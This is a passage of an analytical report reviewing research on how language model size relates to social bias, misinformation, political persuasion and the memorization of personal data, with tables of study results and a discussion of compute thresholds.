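A score of 0 does not prove that a model is fair. A model that chose among the three options at random would also score about 0, because its wrong answers would match and contradict the stereotype equally often. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), a paper on what it calls "vacuous neutrality" in small models, therefore examines both bias scores and how well a model answers. Parrish and colleagues warn that each category uses only a few dozen templates and that the stereotypes are American.

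Their results already suggested an effect of size. In ambiguous contexts, 56 percent of the smaller RoBERTa model's errors matched the stereotype, compared with 59 percent of the larger one's. The figures were 62 and 68 percent for the smaller and larger DeBERTaV3 models, and about 77 percent for UnifiedQA, the largest model they tested, with 11 billion parameters. In one template, the question was whether an obese student or a student who was not obese had a sloppy dormitory room. UnifiedQA chose the obese student 80 percent of the time and never chose the other student.

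### Language models of different sizes

Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, examined this pattern in three families of older models, none larger than 3 billion parameters. They first asked models from two of the families to fill in the pronoun in sentences such as "___ worked as an engineer". The larger models leaned more strongly towards the gender that is more common in the occupation.

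A second test used pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "The engineer informed the client that she would need more time" and the same sentence with "he". The model has to work out who needs more time, and the answer should not change with the pronoun. Larger models were more accurate, and the pronoun changed their answers less often. But a growing share of their remaining errors followed the stereotype:

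| Family | Size | Errors that follow the stereotype | Errors that go against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Base | 17% | 3% |
| DeBERTa | Large | 29% | 3% |
| DeBERTa | Extra large | 41% | 0% |
| RoBERTa | Base | 11% | 6% |
| RoBERTa | Large | 21% | 1% |
| T5 | Base | 9% | 7% |
| T5 | Large | 15% | 5% |
| T5 | 3 billion | 16% | 1% |

Tal and colleagues conclude that larger models behave in a more biased way, which is one reading of their results. If a base DeBERTa model made 100 errors and the extra-large one made 30, about 17 of the base model's errors would be stereotyped, compared with about 12 of the extra-large model's. The rest would have nothing to do with gender. Stereotyped errors would be a larger share of the extra-large model's errors, but its users would encounter fewer of them.

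Ganguli and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested a single family of eight models, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all post-trained on the same human feedback. This is about as close to a controlled experiment on size as the literature gets, and it produced a different pattern on each of three tests:

| Test, with no instruction about bias | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, ambiguous contexts | Near 0 below 22 billion parameters | Up to about 0.20 |
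| Correlation between pronouns and real employment figures | About 0.6 | About 0.6 |
| Law course admissions, gap between Black and white students | Near 0 below 52 billion | 15 points against Black students at 52 billion, 3 points at 175 billion |

The low BBQ scores of the smaller models do not seem to come from random guessing, because accuracy in clear contexts was consistently high.

The researchers then added a sentence asking for an unbiased answer. This cut the 175-billion-parameter model's BBQ score by about 43 percent. When they also had the model reason first about how to avoid stereotyping, the score fell by about 84 percent. The instruction helped larger models more, so the models with the most bias by default were also the easiest to correct. On the admissions test, the 52-billion-parameter model overcorrected. When told to ignore race, it favoured Black students by about 5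 points.

Ganguli and colleagues reported that this ability emerges at 22 billion parameters. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that lower limit. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) is more sceptical about the ability itself and finds that models use outside feedback poorly when they correct themselves. In any case, an instruction only helps if somebody thinks to write it and names the problem in it. For example, a recruiter who asks a model to ignore race may not think to mention dialect.

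Hofmann and colleagues studied dialect bias in 12 models. They gave each model pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, as well as unpaired tweets in each dialect. They then measured the probability each model assigned to various adjectives as descriptions of the writer. The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". These associations were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded from Americans describing African Americans, in studies going back to 1933. When the researchers named African Americans explicitly instead, most of the models gave more favourable adjectives than people had in any of those studies.

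The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In invented trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1 percent of the others. In invented murder cases, they sentenced 27.7 percent of the first group and 22.8 percent of the second to death. These trials are unrealistic, but they isolate the effect of the dialect. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggest that a general bias against non-standard writing does not explain the results.

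Larger models understood African American English better and showed less open prejudice, but their prejudice against the dialect was stronger. The largest size class appears to contain only GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, unlike the smaller models in the comparison. Size and post-training are therefore mixed up at the top of the range. A further comparison helps to separate them, because GPT-3 is the predecessor of GPT-3.5 and had no such training. The table gives the average favourability of the five adjectives that each model associated most strongly with the group, from −2 to 2:

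| | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, named openly | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Writers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Human feedback greatly improved the model's answers to questions about African Americans but had no significant effect on its prejudice against the dialect. The fall in open prejudice among the largest models may therefore have little to do with size. Feedback is a less plausible explanation for the rise in dialect prejudice, which is more likely due to size or the larger amount of training text that came with it.

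### Associations and decisions in GPT-4 and Claude 3

GPT-4 answered 98 percent of BBQ's ambiguous questions correctly, according to Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. With that accuracy, its score in ambiguous contexts cannot exceed 0.02 even if every error is stereotyped. To find out whether the stereotypes had really gone, the researchers adapted a test from psychology. They gave eight models a list of words and asked them to write one of two group labels after each. Their preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), gives the score, which for a test about gender and school subjects amounts to:

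bias = (share of the girl's words that are humanities) + (share of the boy's words that are sciences) − 1

In one run GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to "girl", five of them humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them sciences. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another run, where it had to choose between "white" and "black" for each word, it put all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black", which gives the maximum score of 1.

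The researchers also had the models make decisions, such as which of two candidates should apply for an executive post and which for a secretarial one. GPT-4 tended to suggest the executive post for the white candidate. Across all eight models, both tests showed bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

Larger models made stronger stereotyped associations. Llama 2 with 13 or 70 billion parameters, for example, tended to show more bias than the 7-billion version. Bias in decisions seemed unrelated to size, although the two Claude 3 models showed the most. The models refused about a fifth of the decisions but none of the word lists, presumably because a word list does not look like a sensitive request. The ranking by size is only approximate for the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

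### Larger image collections

Most experiments on size vary the number of parameters, but *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) varied the amount of training data. It compared models of the same design that match images with text, trained on either 400 million or 2 billion captioned images from LAION. The test pictures showed 597 volunteers in identical grey T-shirts, and the models had to choose among eight labels, including "human being", "gorilla" and "criminal".

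With more data, the models were less likely to label people as animals. For "criminal", the result depended on the number of parameters:

| Change in the probability of "criminal" with more data | Black men | Latino men |
|---|---|---|
| Larger design (428 million parameters) | +65% | +69% |
| Smaller designs (about 150 million) | −20% | −47% |

Testing only the smaller models would have suggested that more data reduces this bias. Hooker's observation that extra capacity goes mostly towards rarer patterns might explain the difference, but the experiment does not test this explanation. Even the larger design is tiny by current standards, and training it took far less compute than any of the legal thresholds.

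Birhane and Prabhu measured nearly 12 percent more hateful content in the larger collection's captions. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes another comparison in which moving to the larger collection doubled the models' gender skew and significantly increased their racial skew. The collection's makers also changed how closely a caption had to match its image, so some of these effects may come from weaker selection rather than size. A developer who added the same number of carefully chosen images might well get a different result.

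### Résumé screening with small models

Hiring is one of the uses where bias matters most, and screening resumes does not require a large model. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) simulated how an employer shortlists job applicants. They used three models derived from Mistral-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters and whose training compute is far below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

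These models turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, rather than writing an answer. A program then measures how similar two embeddings are. The researchers compared the embeddings of 571 job descriptions with those of 554 real résumés in nine occupations, from teacher to chief executive. At the top of each résumé they put one of 120 first names typical of Black or white men or women, followed by the surname Williams. The résumés most similar to a job description formed its shortlist. If the names made no difference, each group should have appeared on the shortlists about equally often.

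White-associated names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1 percent of the tests, and female names in 11.1 percent. Black men fared worst and were at a disadvantage in up to 100 percent of the tests, depending on the comparison. These percentages are shares of tests, not applicants' chances of selection, and they include any statistically significant advantage, however small.

The direction of the racial bias was also less stable than the headline figure suggests. Wilson and Caliskan report that matching names for frequency in a different way could change whether Black or white names did better in most tests. The models may therefore have been reacting partly to how often a name appeared in their training text, which would still disadvantage applicants with rare names. Shortening the résumés increased the number of biased outcomes by 22.2 percent, probably because the name then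 made up more of the text.

The study shows that a model this small can produce a strongly unequal shortlist. Because it was a simulation, it does not show that any employer rejected anyone this way. Wachter's example of racist and sexist text from Aleph Alpha also showed that small models can be biased, but the résumé study measures how often the bias occurs, in a task that affects people's income.

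### Newer models in hiring tests

The pattern of bias in chat models has since changed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 13 of them on résumés that differed only in the name, asking for a yes or no on each. GPT-3.5, the oldest well-known model in the group, was the only one that favoured white candidates and the only one that significantly favoured men. It said yes to men 1.92 percentage points more often. Its answers differed within 2,577 pairs of résumés, and 1,750 of those pairs favoured the man. These figures imply about 48,000 pairs in total, so GPT-3.5 gave the man and the woman the same answer about 95 percent of the time. Still, if it screened 100,000 women and 100,000 equally qualified men, about 1,900 fewer women would get a yes.

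| Model | Gender gap in percentage points (positive favours men) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.11, not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.03, not significant |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −2.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −5.80 |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, had the largest gender gap of the 13 models, and it favoured women. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 had less than half that gap. The models that favoured women also tended to favour Black candidates, and the paper suggests that post-training may have pushed both preferences in the same direction. This fits the admissions test by Ganguli and colleagues, in which a model told to ignore race came to favour Black students.

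*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés without names as a control. One Gemini model rated a weak candidate for a fraud-related job lower when the résumé had a name, whether the name suggested a Black, Hispanic or white person. One Claude model rated a strong human-resources candidate higher with a man's or a woman's name than with none, while DeepSeek did so only with a woman's name. The bias varied with the model and the résumé, and comparing only Black with white names would have missed some of it.

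There is still little public evidence on the flagship models of late 2026. The newer hiring tests suggest that chat models no longer fit the old assumption that a biased model will always disadvantage women and Black applicants. The assumption may still hold for the embedding models in search tools, which developers train mostly to match texts rather than to answer politely.

### Why the results conflict

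| Study | What grew | What it measured | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tal and colleagues | Parameters | Pronouns for occupations | More stereotyped |
| Tal and colleagues | Parameters | Errors about pronouns | Fewer, but more one-sided |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Parameters | BBQ without an instruction | More bias |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Parameters | Open prejudice | Less |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Parameters | Dialect prejudice | More |
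| Bai and colleagues | Parameters, approximately | Word associations | Stronger |
| Bai and colleagues | Parameters, approximately | Decisions | No clear change |
| Birhane and colleagues | Training images | "Criminal" label | More in larger models, less in smaller ones |

Measures of association mostly rise with model size, as one would expect, since larger models learn the patterns in their training text more thoroughly, including stereotypes. Measures of error tend to fall because larger models make fewer mistakes of every kind. A model's decisions depend on both its associations and its errors, and on the developer's post-training, so it is not surprising that they show no clear trend.

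Results also depend on how the question is asked. Bai and colleagues made models choose between two people and found discrimination against minorities. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* asked about one résumé at a time and mostly found the reverse. Recruitment involves both kinds of judgement, and a model could be biased in opposite directions on them. It might say yes to Black applicants slightly more often than to white ones, but still give the white applicant the better job when it has to divide two jobs between two people.

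Post-training widens the gap between results on different bias tests because it works best on bias that people can see. Human raters mark down a racist remark, but they can't spot a slightly lower estimate of somebody's intelligence without comparing hundreds of answers. A developer who relies on tests of visible bias, such as BBQ, could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the bias has gone away.

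Researchers have found bias in models of every size, from image models with 150 million parameters to GPT-4, which supports Wachter's basic claim. The stronger claim, that bias does not grow with size, is true of some decisions. But word associations become more biased as models get larger, and so does dialect prejudice in the models tested so far. Almost all of this growth happened well below 10^25 FLOP, and there seems to be no controlled comparison of models above and below that threshold. A threshold there might identify the models with the most biased associations, but the hiring tests give little reason to think it would identify those that make the most unequal decisions.

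Model size probably contributes to biased associations, but post-training can outweigh its effect on decisions. When told to ignore race, Ganguli and colleagues' 175-billion-parameter model was 15 percentage points less likely to admit Black students after 50 steps of training on human feedback, and 10 points more likely to admit them after 1,000 steps.

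## Misinformation and model size

Misinformation does most of its harm by spreading, so its audience matters as much as the model. A biased ranking, by contrast, can harm an applicant even if nobody else sees it. Language models add to misinformation in three ways, and model size affects each one differently. They repeat falsehoods from their training data or the web, propagandists use them to write false content in bulk, and they can persuade people to change their minds.

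### Popular falsehoods

Models invent answers about facts that rarely appear in their training data, but they can also give a false answer because the falsehood appears there often. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls this an imitative falsehood. The paper presents 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model tested, with 350 million parameters, answered only that you smash a mirror. The largest, with 175 billion, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

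Larger models generally did worse. An answer counts as truthful if it states nothing false, so "no comment" passes, and the researchers recorded separately whether each answer was informative. Their figures for GPT-3 give this breakdown:

| GPT-3 model | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 14% | 23% | 63% |
| 1.3 billion | 19% | 13% | 68% |
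| 6.7 billion | 19% | 4% | 76% |
| 175 billion | 18% | 2% | 80% |

The larger models gave slightly more answers that were both true and informative than the smaller models did, but far fewer that were true but uninformative. Much of the smallest model's truthfulness came from answers that contained little information. Still, a user of the largest model would have got more false answers than a user of the smallest.

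The researchers' choice of questions also put the largest model at a disadvantage. To select 437 of the questions, they dropped candidates that this model consistently answered correctly. But on the other 380, its average truth score was still lower than the smallest model's (0.28 against 0.38), and a second family of models, which was not used to select questions, showed the same trend. Larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words in a question to turn it into ordinary trivia, so the trend seems specific to questions where a popular answer is wrong.

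Changing the prompt made more difference than changing the model's size. A prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised the 175-billion-parameter model's share of true answers from 20 to 58 percent, though only 21 percent of its answers were both true and informative. A person with internet access gave true answers to 94 percent of the questions.

Training could also reverse the trend. Lin and colleagues include later results from other laboratories on a multiple-choice version of the test. Anthropic trained models to behave as if every conversation began with a request for helpful, honest and harmless answers, and at the largest sizes their scores rose with size. Anthropic's models without that training showed the original downward trend. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained on human feedback, also improved at the largest sizes, but slowly. The 2021 finding is best read as applying to models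 that only predict text, which few people use as chatbots today.

### Chatbots that search the web

Most chatbots can now search the web, so they can also repeat falsehoods that appeared after their training. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, regularly tests how leading chatbots handle them. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims in 18 percent of their responses in August 2024 and 35 percent in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero.

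The remaining 51 percent of responses in 2024, and 65 percent in 2025, neither repeated the claim nor declined to answer. The chatbots became more likely both to mislead people and to give them a proper answer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links both changes to developers giving the chatbots web access and updating them to decline less often. Developers also have to choose how often a model should decline when they deal with hallucination, in small models as well as large ones.

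False-claim rates in the August 2025 audit varied widely by chatbot, with 10 percent for Claude, 40 percent for ChatGPT and 57 percent for Inflection AI's Pi (Euronews, 2025). By January 2026 the average for 11 chatbots was just over 28 percent, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The later audit used only ten false claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeated would account for ten percentage points of the average. Because NewsGuard asks only about known falsehoods, the average is also weak evidence of how often chatbots are wrong on ordinary news questions.

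A test in July 2026 gave a more favourable result. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies, and asked six chatbots two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. Search engines failed to challenge the narratives more often, even though NPR generously passed them if the first page had one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the search engines. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context.

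The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested ordinary questions instead. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages. The 30 questions came from real searches, such as why the US bombed Yemen. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, but what kind of problem depended on the assistant:

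| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini came last overall because of its sourcing, but had the fewest significant accuracy problems. The 45 percent figure overstates how much false content the assistants produced, because it includes correct statements with the wrong link, which are a fault in a news service but not misinformation. The journalists did not know which assistant wrote each answer, but they were judging products that compete with their employers for readers. They also tested the free versions from May and June 2025. The EBU was still citing the 45 percent figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

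Newer models can be very accurate when the question contains no false details. In February 2026, researchers at Stanford gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reporting in six regions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that the best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6 percent right. All six did worst on Hindi news, where they averaged 79 percent, often because they relied on English-language sources. Over 70 percent of all errors occurred because a chatbot found no relevant article or used the wrong one. When the researchers added a false detail to the question, the accuracy of four leading models fell from 88–96 percent to 19–70 percent.

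None of these audits can isolate the effect of model size, because companies rarely publish it and each chatbot has its own search system. Still, the results don't suggest a strong effect. At the time of the EBU study, the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, well above the European threshold. A fifth of ChatGPT's answers had significant accuracy problems. In the Stanford test, the small GPT-4o mini did worst, as expected, but Gemini 3 Flash slightly outscored the more expensive Gemini 3 Pro.

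What a chatbot finds on the web matters at least as much. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper in which AI tools were wrong more often when reliable sources were scarce and questionable ones plentiful. A propagandist can create these conditions by publishing many articles on a subject that few others cover. *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network 33 percent of the time. Fact checks sometimes help, but the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots gave false answers about claims it had already corrected.

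### Propaganda in bulk

A model can produce fake news articles if it writes fluently and follows instructions, and models far below today's compute thresholds could do both years ago. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 23,000 articles from a propaganda site with ties to Russia, published before and after its operators started using GPT-3, a model that took about 3 percent of 10^25 FLOP to train. After the change, the site doubled its output and its articles stayed as persuasive as before, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The operators may have had other reasons to expand at the same time, so AI may not account for the whole increase.

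In an earlier experiment that also used GPT-3, researchers showed Americans either real foreign propaganda or articles written by the model. Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* concludes that foreign actors could use AI to write persuasive propaganda.

More recent campaigns have relied on consumer products. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that the pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload produced 587 pieces of content in eight months, most of them with the help of AI. The researchers who tracked the campaign attribute its increased output to free online tools. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write comments criticizing a Taiwanese game, and then an article claiming that the game had faced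 a backlash. OpenAI disrupted four China-linked operations between March and June 2025.

OpenAI can detect such campaigns because they run on its service. A group that runs a small downloaded model on its own computers leaves no record with any AI company, and outsiders usually can't tell from a finished article which model wrote it. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent large commercial models, though nobody knows by how much.

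Counting articles is also easier than finding out whether anyone believed them. Josh Goldstein, who worked on the GPT-3 experiment, told Hanks, a journalist at The Debrief, that a campaign isn't necessarily effective just because it uses AI. Oxford Analytica's *AI has enhanced China’s US disinformation campaigns* concludes that China's information operations have had limited impact so far but could have more in the longer term. The sceptics seem right about most campaigns. A site that publishes twice as many articles does not automatically get twice as many readers, and an AI model cannot give it a reputation or a loyal audience.

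An investigator at the detection company Alethea told Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that AI has lowered costs enough for many more firms to offer influence campaigns as a service. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed people in Taiwan and India who create or counter such content. They argue that attention to deceptive deepfakes has obscured a more ordinary use of AI, which is to make persuasion more efficient. Small models are well suited to this use because they are cheap to run.

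### Persuasion by a single message

A model that argues well for true claims can also argue well for false ones, so persuasion can spread misinformation even though it isn't misinformation in itself. Researchers have measured the effect of model size on persuasion more carefully than on any other part of this subject.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 messages on ten American political issues, then tested the messages on 25,982 people (*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, later published in PNAS). Persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, so going from 1 to 10 billion parameters helped about as much as going from 10 to 100 billion. The largest models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller.

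The advantage of larger models seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. Once a model can do both, making it larger probably does little to improve a single message. This may be why GPT-3 was good enough for the Russian-linked site.

### Persuasion in conversation

A conversation gives a model more opportunities to persuade, because it can answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the results with a control group's. Conversations with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 percent more than a written message from the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect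 remained.

To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave a set of open models the same basic training for conversation. Among these, each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.83 points to the average change in opinion. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, it added only 0.32 points, and the margin of error (from −1.18 to 1.85) leaves open whether size had any effect at all. The most advanced models in the study show why:

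| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 × 10^25 | 8.62 points |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11.76 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 10.51 points |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 9.05 points |

Grok-3 probably took about twelve times as much compute to train as the newer GPT-4o but was less persuasive. In a direct comparison, the two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, which the researchers attributed to post-training. Using all the models together, they estimated that a hundredfold increase in compute beyond the frontier would add only about 3.2 points.

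The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive on purpose. They trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. Another model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the scoring model picked one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 to about 9 points, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The largest Llama 3.1 model took about 50 times as much compute as the smallest, so the expected gain from size alone is:

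1.83 × log10(50) ≈ 3.1 points

Choosing among replies therefore increased the small model's persuasiveness about as much as 50 times the training compute would have. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. That seems plausible, but their scoring model was a version of GPT-4o, so the result still depended on a large model. Anyone who avoided OpenAI would have to train their own scoring model, and a smaller one might not choose replies as well.

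### The cost in accuracy

The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims. Of eight strategies, telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. Its average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. Personalising the argument to the user added less than half a point on average.

But the claims also became less reliable. With the instruction to use facts, 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, against 78 percent with other instructions. The researchers also estimated which combinations of model, training and instructions were the most persuasive. In those conversations, models made 22.1 claims on average and 29.7 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent across the whole study:

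Most persuasive conditions: 22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation

Average: 5.6 × 0.16 ≈ 0.9 inaccurate claims per conversation

The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model producing a lot of facts soon runs out of good ones. If so, a campaign could spread a lot of misinformation without meaning to, just by using the most persuasive settings.

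Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones when both had received the same training, which was not true of the text-predicting models in *TruthfulQA*. Post-training also obscured the relationship between size and accuracy. In one experiment, more than 30 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, although GPT-4.5 probably took about 280 times as much compute to train.

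A follow-up study gives more evidence that the amount of information matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders, including world champion debaters, over 18,978 conversations. The AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the elite debaters. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

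That study was designed to compare AI with people, so it does not replicate the earlier result on size. It does suggest that small models share part of the AI's advantage, since they can also write 300 words in a few seconds, though their arguments may be weaker.

The researchers recruited and paid the participants in all these experiments. Outside a survey, many people would leave a conversation about housing policy long before the seventh exchange. Hackenburg and colleagues call this perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion in practice.

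### Capability, post-training and distribution

Persuasion has the clearest link to capability, because it increases with compute when post-training stays the same. But in the models people use, post-training and instructions can easily outweigh that increase. The number of people reached can outweigh both, as it can with false answers. A small model that changes opinions half as much as a large one has a larger total effect if it reaches more than twice as many people.

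Bulk propaganda depends even more on distribution, since writing it no longer requires an advanced model. Capability could matter more if propagandists move from articles to conversations, as some influence operations reportedly have, because it is harder for a model to hold a long conversation without being recognized as AI than to write an article.

Whether a chatbot repeats falsehoods depends mainly on how its developer trained it to handle doubtful claims and on what its search system finds. The harm this causes depends on how many people use the chatbot. According to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026), 10 percent of respondents in a worldwide survey now use AI chatbots for news, three points more than a year earlier. The most popular chatbots probably run largely on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the European threshold may cover the models behind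 many of the answers these people read. But it would cover them only because large models happen to be popular, and a company could switch its free users to a smaller model at any time.

The threshold is much less useful against propagandists, who can choose any model that suits them. The method that made Llama 3.1 8B about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o is applied while the model is in use, so it adds nothing to the model's own training compute, which is less than a tenth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

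## Personal data and model size

Misinformation needs an audience to do much harm, but a data protection breach does not. A company that copies a private phone number into its training data without a valid legal reason has already broken European law, even if nobody ever sees the number again. That law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and covers any information about an identifiable person. Breaches involving a model can happen in four ways:

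| What happens | Example | GDPR rule most directly at stake |
|---|---|---|
| A developer collects personal data for training | A web crawler copies a sports club's member list | Every use of personal data needs a legal basis (Article 6) |
| The model reproduces personal data | It gives a stranger a member's phone number | Legal basis, and confidentiality (Article 5) |
| Somebody uses the model to infer private attributes | It estimates a forum user's income from old posts | Legal basis, with stricter conditions for health, religion and other sensitive data (Article 9) |
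| The model states falsehoods about a person | It invents a criminal conviction | Personal data must be accurate (Article 5) |

### Collecting personal data

The amount of personal data a developer collects depends on how much text it gathers and how well it filters that text, not on the model's number of parameters. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) searched the Pile, a public collection of 383 billion tokens. They estimated that it contains about 12.6 million instances of email addresses, 4.4 million of IP addresses (which identify a device on the internet) and 300,000 of North American phone numbers. The Pythia models, a family built for research, were all trained on the Pile, so the one with 70 million parameters involved the same collection of personal data as the one with 12 billion.

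Training compute rises with the amount of text, but it is only a rough guide to how much personal data a developer collected. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, with less than a twentieth of the compute. Unless Alibaba's filters were much better than Meta's, it probably collected more personal data for the smaller model than Meta did for the larger one.

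### Memorization and extraction

Researchers test for memorization by checking what a model produces, because they can't look up a phone number in its parameters. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a passage extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when given the text that came before it in the training data. In the paper's example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789". The number is extractable if, given "My phone number is", the model's most likely continuation is "555-6789".

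They tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. The extractable share rose with model size, prompt length and how often a passage occurred in the training data. All three trends were log-linear, so each tenfold increase in any one of them added a roughly consistent number of percentage points. A tenfold increase in parameters added 19 points. The largest model reproduced 33 percent of the test passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65 percent after 450, or about 34 points for each tenfold increase in prompt length.

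These percentages overstate ordinary memorization, because the researchers chose many passages that the Pile repeats often. In a random sample of long passages, the largest model reproduced the ending of 7 percent and the smallest 4 percent. GPT-2 XL, which had not trained on the Pile, reproduced 2 percent, because any good model can continue predictable text such as a list of consecutive numbers. Subtracting that 2 percent leaves roughly 5 percent for the largest model and 2 percent for the smallest.

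Two recent studies used Pythia models to examine personal data. Subramani and colleagues checked 483 personal details from the Pile by hand and tested how many each model reproduced exactly. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) counted the different real email addresses each model produced in 5,000 answers. The addresses came from the publicly released Enron emails, which are part of the Pile.

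| Pythia model | Email addresses reproduced (Subramani and colleagues) | Phone numbers reproduced (Subramani and colleagues) | Real email addresses in 5,000 answers (Makhlouf and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | Not tested | Not tested | 1 |
| 160 million | 2.3% | 1.6% | 6 |
| 410 million | 8.4% | 4.9% | 88 |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 3.3% | Not tested |
| 1.4 billion | 16.4% | 3.3% | 263 |
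| 2.8 billion | 19.6% | 1.6% | Not tested |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 3.3% | Not tested |

The number of real addresses grew about fortyfold from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a ninefold increase in size. The phone numbers in the third column show no trend, but the percentages correspond to one, two or three numbers out of 61, so the test could hardly have detected a trend. Makhlouf and colleagues checked against a much larger set of phone numbers, and their counts rose with size, from 3 at 70 million parameters to 90 at 1.4 billion.

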